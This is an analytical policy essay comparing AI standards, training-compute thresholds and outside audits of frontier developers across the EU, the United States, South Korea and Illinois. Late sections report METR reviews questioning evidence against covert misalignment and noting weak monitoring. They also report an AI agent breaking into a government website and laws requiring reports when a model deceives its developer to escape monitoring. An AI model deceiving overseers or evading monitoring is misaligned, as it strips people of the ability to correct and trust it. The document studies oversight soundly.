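The university admissions software shows how the requirements in the first line differ despite their matching words. Under NIST's framework, the company records the 78 per cent and decides whether it is good enough. Under ISO/IEC 42001, 78 is acceptable because the company's own minimum was 75. AI Verify's toolkit can alter the input data slightly and measure how far accuracy falls, perhaps to 70 per cent, but does not classify the result as a pass or a failure. In the EU, a regulator could reject the company's threshold. The matching words fairly summarise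 what each document is about, but a company could satisfy the other three columns and still be unable to sell its software in the EU.

Dhiman's paper, published in August 2026, tries to reconcile NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU act without hiding such differences. It sorts their contents into eight areas, such as data quality and human oversight. A company links each control in a shared list to the clauses it comes from and to the evidence that the company has applied it. In one example, a bank runs a single bias evaluation of its credit-scoring system and uses the results for certification, internal risk management and the EU's requirements. Dhiman warns that a voluntary certificate is not evidence of legal compliance, and calls confusing the two a "category error".

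Dhiman calls the mismatch between the EU's and NIST's ideas of risk "irreducible". The EU mostly classifies risk in advance, through a list of high-risk uses, while NIST's framework calls for companies to measure risk in context. Credit scoring is on the EU's list, so the bank's system is legally high-risk even if the bank measures only a small risk. A system whose use is not listed could still turn out to be dangerous. Dhiman advises companies to record the legal classification and the measured risk separately, so that a low measurement never cancels a legal duty.

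This is sound advice, but "irreducible" is a little too strong. The EU exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, so deciding whether a system belongs in the legal category already requires a judgement about context. The exemption would not help the bank, because credit scoring profiles people. Dhiman acknowledges that the paper's promised reduction in duplicated work is untested.

### Why Europe needed its own standards

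CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards as European ones, which is quicker than writing new ones. For the AI Act's quality management duty, the obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had assessed the standard and found it unsuitable. The standard and the act differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

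The JRC had described the same problem in 2024. International standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose that the admissions software wrongly rejects 200 good applicants a year. The company expects 2 per cent of them to sue and each case to cost €20,000:

200 × 0.02 × €20,000 = €80,000.

A company that considers only its own losses will not spend €150,000 to correct the fault. Under the act, the company must also consider what happens to the 200 applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment when a system could seriously affect people, and the JRC thought European standards could reuse some of its clauses. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide how much harm to others is acceptable.

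Many existing documents contained only recommendations, and a company cannot be presumed to comply with the law merely for following a document with no requirements. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

Writing new standards took much longer than planned, which contributed to the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the deadline for the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The JRC attributed earlier delays to difficulty reaching consensus on what new work the act required.

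In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if national members approve it at the consultation stage. Comments from that consultation are then held until the next edition. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, but it means companies may have to rely on a standard with faults already pointed out during the consultation.

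The first standard for the act, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, 15 months after the original deadline, and it took legal effect on 14 October, once the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal. It appears to be the only standard for the act cited by early December. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as future work.

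The first European standard to take effect is therefore also about how a company organises itself. It is written around the act's duties, so it should direct more attention to the rejected applicants than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but following it does not show that a company's software is accurate.

The Commission now wants to reform the whole standard-setting system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a plan to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. That would help makers of batteries and construction products, which the plan also covers. Four years is still very long for AI. In 2024, the JRC noted that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including generative AI.

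### Who writes the standards

National standards bodies appoint the experts who sit on JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. Outsiders cannot easily find out whom these experts work for. The code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on the interests these experts represent.

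In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 55 per cent of 143 committee members worked for companies or consultancies. Kroet (2025) also covered this figure in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. The Commission cites a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be compatible, because a self-employed consultant could be classed as an "independent" in the questionnaire and as a consultancy in the campaigners' count. The questionnaire result also depends on who answered.

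Neither count shows who can afford to attend dozens of meetings over several years. A large technology company can make attending part of an engineer's job. The EU pays part of the cost for groups representing consumers, small businesses and workers, with average yearly grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, €1.65 million to Small Business Standards and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. These grants have to cover the groups' standards work in every field, from toys to machinery.

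The grants do help these groups participate. ANEC has experts in all the committee's working groups, and Small Business Standards chairs the one responsible for quality management and risk management. The environmental coalition ECOS, which receives €833,000 a year, seems mostly to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and their cost remain obstacles for such groups.

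The Commission considers industry's central role reasonable because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This argument is persuasive for questions such as how to log a system's errors. It is less so for whether software must be accurate for every group of applicants or only on average, because that requires deciding how much mistakes about each group matter. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* quotes academics who point out that following the standards is voluntary in law, but that most companies can hardly do without the presumption of compliance it brings.

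JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a company weakened a particular clause. In New York City, by contrast, anyone can read the comments that companies submitted on the hiring-audit rules. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but not for drafts or minutes. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

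### What small states gain

Shared standards can save a lot of duplicated work. If five countries each demand their own €100,000 test of the admissions software, the maker pays €500,000 and may decide not to sell in the smallest country. If all five accept one report, it pays €100,000. Shared standards also give a government with two or three AI specialists a method it could not have written itself, and it doesn't have to build a laboratory.

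World Trade Organization rules also generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. This requirement is mildly coercive, and the exception leaves room for decisions like the EU's on ISO/IEC 42001.

European standards also spread beyond the EU through CEN and CENELEC, whose members must adopt every European standard as a national one. These members include the national standards bodies of Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia. EN 18286 will therefore become a British and a Turkish standard, although the AI Act is not law in either country. Both countries will get the full text, but not the Act's presumption of compliance, its requirement for a technical file, or an authority that can ask to see that file.

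A shared standard can spare governments from repeating product tests if it sets a common test method, even if their pass marks differ. A management certificate cannot replace a product test, because it does not show whether the software is right for 78 per cent of applicants or 61 per cent. With a common method, a small country where a quarter of university applicants went to school abroad could accept another country's test report, see the figure of 61 per cent and refuse the software, even if the country that ran the test had approved it.

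## Training-compute thresholds in the United States, the EU and South Korea

The general-purpose models behind chatbots have no single use to test, unlike university admissions software, and regulators can't tell from a list of high-risk uses which models could be dangerous. Several governments therefore identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. A US executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in 2023. The EU chose 10²⁵. South Korea adopted 10²⁶ in 2026, but added conditions that may exempt every existing model.

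### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using huge amounts of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the computation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

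6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is almost four times the EU's threshold but well under half the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of this size. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. Training a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion per token on 20 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds.

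Developers can also calculate the total from their hardware. If 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 per cent of their top speed for 70 days (about 6 million seconds), together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.9 × 10²⁵ in total.

Writers often confuse the total number of operations with the number per second, because "FLOPs" can mean either. The Korean act refers to the cumulative total, but Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* and Min both describe the threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, a speed that would require about 16 million clusters like the one in the example.

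### Why regulators use this number

Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends training compute as a measure mainly on practical grounds. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know approximately how much compute they will use before they start, when a government can still ask for precautions such as better protection against theft. Benchmark scores are available only once the model exists, and a developer might be able to lower them without making the model much less capable, whereas using less compute to stay under a threshold generally reduces capability. Cloud companies could also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

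The measure also mostly spares small developers. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a price that Heim considered optimistic in 2024, the example run would cost about $48 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations about $125 million. These figures exclude salaries and the experiments before the final run.

The link between computation and danger is looser. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but its practical abilities can improve in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Even so, a regulator concerned about a dangerous task usually needs to know whether a model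 can complete it, which a compute total cannot show.

Both works therefore recommend the threshold as a first filter. A model that crosses it should be examined more closely to determine how dangerous it is.

### From Washington to Brussels and Sacramento

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Companies had to tell the federal government about models they were training or planning to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because a small specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen. According to Heim, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ by April 2024, though one appeared to have passed the biological threshold.

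The order treated these numbers as interim. The Commerce Secretary was supposed to define better technical conditions and update them regularly, but the department had not finished a replacement when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The European Commission said this would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American threshold was instead meant for the next generation of models.

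In the EU, a model that exceeds the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

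California returned to a threshold of 10²⁶. Its legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature then passed a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026. New York and other states also use 10²⁶, and some of these laws also take the developer's size into account. California's technology department recommends each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

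### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a category for "high-performance" AI that is separate from its rules on high-impact uses. The act left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, the day before the act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. A system falls into this category only if it meets three conditions:

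- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

| Part | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | South Korea's act and decree |
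|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | More than 10²⁵, unless the developer successfully contests it | At least 10²⁶, plus two further conditions |
| Models below the threshold | Not covered unless the Commerce Secretary changed the conditions | The Commission can designate them | Not covered |
| Changing the threshold | Commerce Secretary | Commission | President, by decree |
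| Object | Models in training or planned | The model | The AI system |
| Method | Red-team tests | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | Risk assessment throughout the system's life |
| Pass mark | None | None | None |
| Assessor | The developer | Mainly the developer | The company |
| Disclosure | Plans and test results to the federal government | Notification and serious incidents to the Commission | Results to the science ministry |
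| Consequence | None for a bad result | A duty to reduce the risks; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Corrective orders; fines of up to 30 million won |

South Korea's maximum fine is roughly one six-thousandth of the cost of 10²⁶ operations at the 2024 price. As with high-impact AI, the ministry's power to give orders matters more than the fine.

The ministry has been working out the details in a draft notice. Companies would have to report an accident within 24 hours, according to *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), August comments from BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. They would then have seven days to report their initial response and 15 days to report the outcome, including the cause and a plan to prevent a recurrence. BSA wants more time. California normally allows 15 days for the first report and requires one within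 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Which models are over the line

Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count of the models above each threshold, because many developers have stopped publishing their training compute. The research group Epoch AI makes estimates from public information, and by June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶, but in March 2026 its database listed xAI's Grok 4 at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. These counts are minimums for December 2026, because developers have trained more large models since.

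The estimates seem to conflict with the Korean government's position. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that no model in South Korea or abroad had reached 10²⁶, but that the government expected some to do so soon. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were already on the market. In January 2026, officials were presenting these safety duties as a world first, but *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government still believed no existing model met the criteria.

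If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the government's January view is correct only if every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations failed at least one of the other two conditions. Grok 4 seems to have used state-of-the-art technology, so the government presumably either doubted the estimates or thought no model posed a broad and serious risk.

Whether it still thinks so is unclear. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report from 14 November, lists the same three conditions but mentions no model that meets them. It also reports that OpenAI told the Australian government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. One intrusion does not prove a broad threat to life or rights, but it weakens the claim that no model on the market could pose one.

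### What the number misses

The most basic problem with a fixed threshold is that training becomes more efficient, so dangerous models can fall below it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate has continued since October 2023, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations then would take about 5 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, half of the EU's threshold. The rate is a rough average and may not apply to every ability. Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are no longer exceptional.

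In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 generates all those tokens, that takes another 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU counts synthetic data generation towards the total, which is still only about a sixth of its threshold. The small model may acquire the particular skill that worries a regulator, even though it won't match the large one in everything.

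Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when somebody uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many. The extra reasoning can let it solve harder problems without changing its training compute.

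Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can add abilities for a small fraction of the original computation. It also makes responsibility for a model harder to assign. California's vetoed bill would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as much as all of Llama 3.1's training. South Korea's draft notice counts the computation used in fine-tuning toward the model's total, and a company that brings a model under the law by substantially changing it takes on all the law's duties.

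Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a customer adds 3 × 10²⁴ to adapt it for hospitals, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶. If the system also meets the other two conditions, the customer must assess risks from the entire training process, though it did only 3 per cent of the training and may never have seen the original data. The developer has no duties under this provision. BSA objects that this puts the whole burden on the company that knows least about how the model was built. The objection is sound, though BSA's members would benefit from a narrower rule. The draft lets companies leave out computation that did not materially improve the model, but does not define "materially".

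There is no agreed standard for which computation to count. Most published estimates cover only the final run of the main training stage, while the EU also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If the final run took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the other two took another 3 × 10²⁴, the model would exceed the EU's threshold but would fall below it in most published estimates.

Some critics reject the measure because of these problems. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds "blunt" and prefers oversight based on performance. Performance is what ultimately matters, but testing it takes a finished model and a lot of expert time. Regulators still need an easy way to decide which models to test first and how to protect them during training. The objections are much stronger against a law that treats every model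 below the threshold as safe.

### Whether the filter's limits travelled with it

The case for using training compute as a filter assumes that somebody can update the threshold, that models above it are tested, and that other rules deal with the dangers it misses. The EU kept more of these conditions than the other governments did. EU officials could use their power to designate models to bring in a distilled model or one that reasons unusually well, but only if they notice it. The EU, California and South Korea did not adopt the separate American threshold for biological models. A biological model trained with 10²⁴ operations would have been at ten times that threshold, but it is far below the thresholds all three did adopt.

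California wrote an interim federal threshold into statute, so only legislators can change it. South Korea's government can act faster, by amending the decree, but it cannot designate a model below 10²⁶, even if the model proves dangerous.

South Korea's larger change is to the order of the steps. In the American and European versions, a company counts the operations and then looks for risks. Under the Korean decree, the company must look for risks only if the system already appears to pose a broad and serious risk. The company can estimate compute before training, but not whether the finished system will meet that condition, so counting compute loses its main practical advantage. A company that has not investigated its model can also more easily believe that the duty does not apply.

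The extra conditions are meant to keep a government with few specialists from spending time on harmless systems, which may pass 10²⁶ as computing gets cheaper. The EU deals with the same problem by letting developers contest the presumption, but they must show why their models are safe.

### Emulation, with a preference for the higher number

South Korea's threshold has the clearest drafting history. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025) says the ministry set the threshold with foreign rules in mind, and gives the American 10²⁶ as its example. A note adds the EU's 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily had traced the Korean figure to a US national security memorandum. The act's safety provision drew partly on California's vetoed bill.

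This is good evidence of emulation, because the ministry cited other governments' thresholds but no results from using them. Hardly any results existed, since Trump had revoked the executive order ten months earlier and California's law was not yet in force.

Competition for AI investment is a likely reason the ministry preferred 10²⁶ to the EU's 10²⁵. Emulation does not explain the choice, since both thresholds came from respected governments. In the same announcement, the ministry described its approach as promoting AI more than regulating it, and Min pointed out that the higher threshold would ensure that very few models qualified. However, the announcement does not name a rival whose rules the ministry feared. The extra risk criteria also date from the drafting stage, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Yoo (2025) reported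 in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that in December 2025 the ministry kept the decree largely as drafted and rejected calls to suspend the duties.

California almost certainly borrowed the federal number, because its law repeats both the figure and the executive order's unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations". It is less clear whether the EU copied the United States. EU negotiators settled on a compute threshold soon after the order, but academics and AI companies had already been recommending one, so both governments may have taken the idea from the same advisers. The EU chose its own number and gave its own justification.

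In March 2026 the South Korean ministry set up a working group on improving the act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to examine whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. The group could keep the 10²⁶ threshold and still restore its role as a filter by making the other two conditions grounds for an exemption. A company above the threshold would then have to assess its model before claiming it was harmless.

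## Outside audits of frontier developers: California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Governments use compute thresholds to decide which developers to watch, but under most of these laws the developer then tests its own model. Since 2024, at least six American state bills and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have included a duty to bring in an outside evaluator or auditor. Legislators or governors have stopped or weakened most of these clauses, but Illinois enacted one in July 2026.

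An outsider could check whether the model is dangerous, whether the developer's safety rules are good enough, or whether the developer followed its own rules. The Illinois audit mostly checks the last of these.

### What companies promised in Seoul

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by May 2024. A framework might commit the company to adding safeguards before it releases a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. The company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

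At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. But they only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", in assessing their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

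CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, suggests that the commitments were undemanding because they were negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. It also cites a tracker in which a campaign group graded how well signatories had kept their promises. Anthropic got a B−, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

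### The audit California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an auditor every year to check compliance with the section containing their main safety duties.

Those duties required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to be able to shut a model down completely. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An auditor checking compliance with that section would have had to consider how dangerous the model was and whether releasing it was reasonable. The bill also put duties on auditors, who could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting what they found.

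Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He was objecting more to how the bill determined which models to cover than to its audit requirement. He then commissioned a report from outside experts, which revived part of the audit idea in June 2025 by proposing that independent specialists evaluate frontier models.

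### Europe's outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, but developers can run them without outside evaluators. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them.

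The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the act. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified outsiders evaluate each model, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable evaluators.

Both exceptions are defensible. Repeating a full evaluation for a minor update would waste the time of the few people able to do one, and a company should not have to delay a model indefinitely because every evaluator is busy. But the company is the first to judge whether either exception applies. If it releases five versions of a model in a year, each slightly more capable than the last, the fifth may be quite different from the one that outsiders evaluated.

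Companies complained during the drafting that outside evaluation went beyond the act, and the text of Article 55 does not require it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions look like a compromise between these positions. The code is also voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and companies that do not sign can try to satisfy the Commission in another way.

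### California and New York settle for disclosure

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced California's next bill, SB 53, without an audit clause. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill that September. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included an audit requirement, which met fierce opposition and was not in the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

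Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess their models. A developer that used no outside evaluators only has to say so. These requirements are close to what companies had promised in Seoul, except that a false statement can now lead to a fine.

CSIS attributes the removals to industry opposition. It calls the final SB 53 a benchmark that "locked in" the lighter approach, because New York then amended RAISE to resemble it. The order of events fits competition and emulation equally well. Both states want to keep AI companies, so New York may have been competing with California. It may also have been emulating California, since its governor could defend a text that California had already accepted without judging where companies would move.

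### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act requires developers to retain a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" if they have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and their group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

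Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside assessors. The section also covers reports on new models and summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The auditor does not have to check incident reports or whistleblower protection, because they are in other sections.

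Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model on 200 questions about making pathogens, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60 per cent correctly. The model scores 55 per cent, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test and followed its rule. A biologist then shows that the model scores 80 per cent when it can search the web. The audit is still correct, because the developer never promised to test the model with web search.

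The auditor could go further in one way, because Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company had announced that its model could not help anyone make a pathogen, an auditor checking the whole section would have to ask whether that was true. However, the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith and does not specify how thoroughly the auditor must investigate. It gives the auditor access to all "materials" that are reasonably necessary, but does not mention running tests on the model.

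Illinois requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of them. New York City's hiring audits had the same weakness.

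Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the act allows the same redactions if they ask for access to the report.

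The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The act does not delay the transparency reports on new models, so they are due from January 2027. Some summaries give different dates. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a note by the law firm McDermott, also puts the start of transparency reporting in 2028.

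If an audit finds a material deviation, the auditor must describe it, explain it and recommend improvements. The act does not require the developer to fix the problem by a certain date or withdraw the model. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, and the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. The act is still stronger than New York City's law, which lets an employer keep using a hiring tool after publishing a terrible audit result.

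The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. In the pathogen example, the developer could replace the 60 per cent threshold with "appropriate safeguards where warranted", a promise it could hardly break. The act sets no minimum standard that would prevent this change. The developer would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the press and rival companies might notice.

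Illinois lets developers decide what to promise, so an audit of those promises is only as demanding as the promises themselves. There is still a respectable argument for this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If Illinois fixed the 200 questions in law, they would probably be useless within a year.

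### What METR tested instead

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published reviews that examine the substance in more depth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents a chain of numbered claims leading to an overall assessment of the risk from its models. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that harmful tendencies Anthropic does not know about are very unlikely to be both severe and pervasive.

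Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

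An Illinois auditor could find, on the same facts, that a company had complied with its framework, because the company would have published its rules, made the assessments they call for and reported the results. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it too weak. The Illinois audit does not require anyone to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion.

Here are the outside checks part by part:

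| Part | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU code | Illinois | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | A model with systemic risk whose developer has signed | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Anthropic's agreement |
| Object | Compliance with safety duties, including limits on release | The model | Compliance with the developer's framework and reporting duties | The argument that risk was low |
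| Method | An audit | Model evaluations | An audit of records and internal controls | A critical reading of the internal report |
| Pass mark | Compliance, including no unreasonable risk | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | "Substantial" compliance | None |
| Assessor | An outside auditor | Qualified outsiders, with two exceptions | An outside auditor | Three METR researchers |
| Disclosure | Redacted report | Results to the Commission | Summary and redacted report | The review |
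| Consequence | Lawsuit by the attorney general | Possible fines for breaking Article 55 | Fines for breaking the framework | None in law |

METR's review has its own weaknesses as a model for legislation. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. But a company that expected worse findings could have refused the review, which the Illinois act does not allow.

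An auditor with more access does not necessarily give the public more information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which important evidence was missing. In Illinois, the developer rather than the auditor explains each redaction.

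Checking whether a developer follows its framework can also require judging how dangerous its models are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a framework requires extra precautions beyond such a threshold, an auditor cannot confirm compliance without deciding whether the model has crossed it. The Illinois audit could become more demanding if auditors make that decision themselves instead of taking the developer's word for it, but the act would also permit the audit to remain a check of signatures and dates.

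### Risks, harm thresholds and deadlines

The laws also differ in which dangers they cover and how quickly developers must report an incident:

| Law or code | Main risks | Harm threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes by models | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 72 hours | Vetoed |
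| SB 53 | The same, plus loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| RAISE | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | January 2027 |
| SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| EU code | As SB 53, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | No fixed number | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025; fines August 2026 |

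The threshold of 50 people determines which risks a framework must address, but developers have to report much smaller events. In Illinois, they must report a loss of control that injures one person. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. They do not have to report deception during a test designed to provoke it.

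The EU code has the widest coverage but gives companies longer to report most incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

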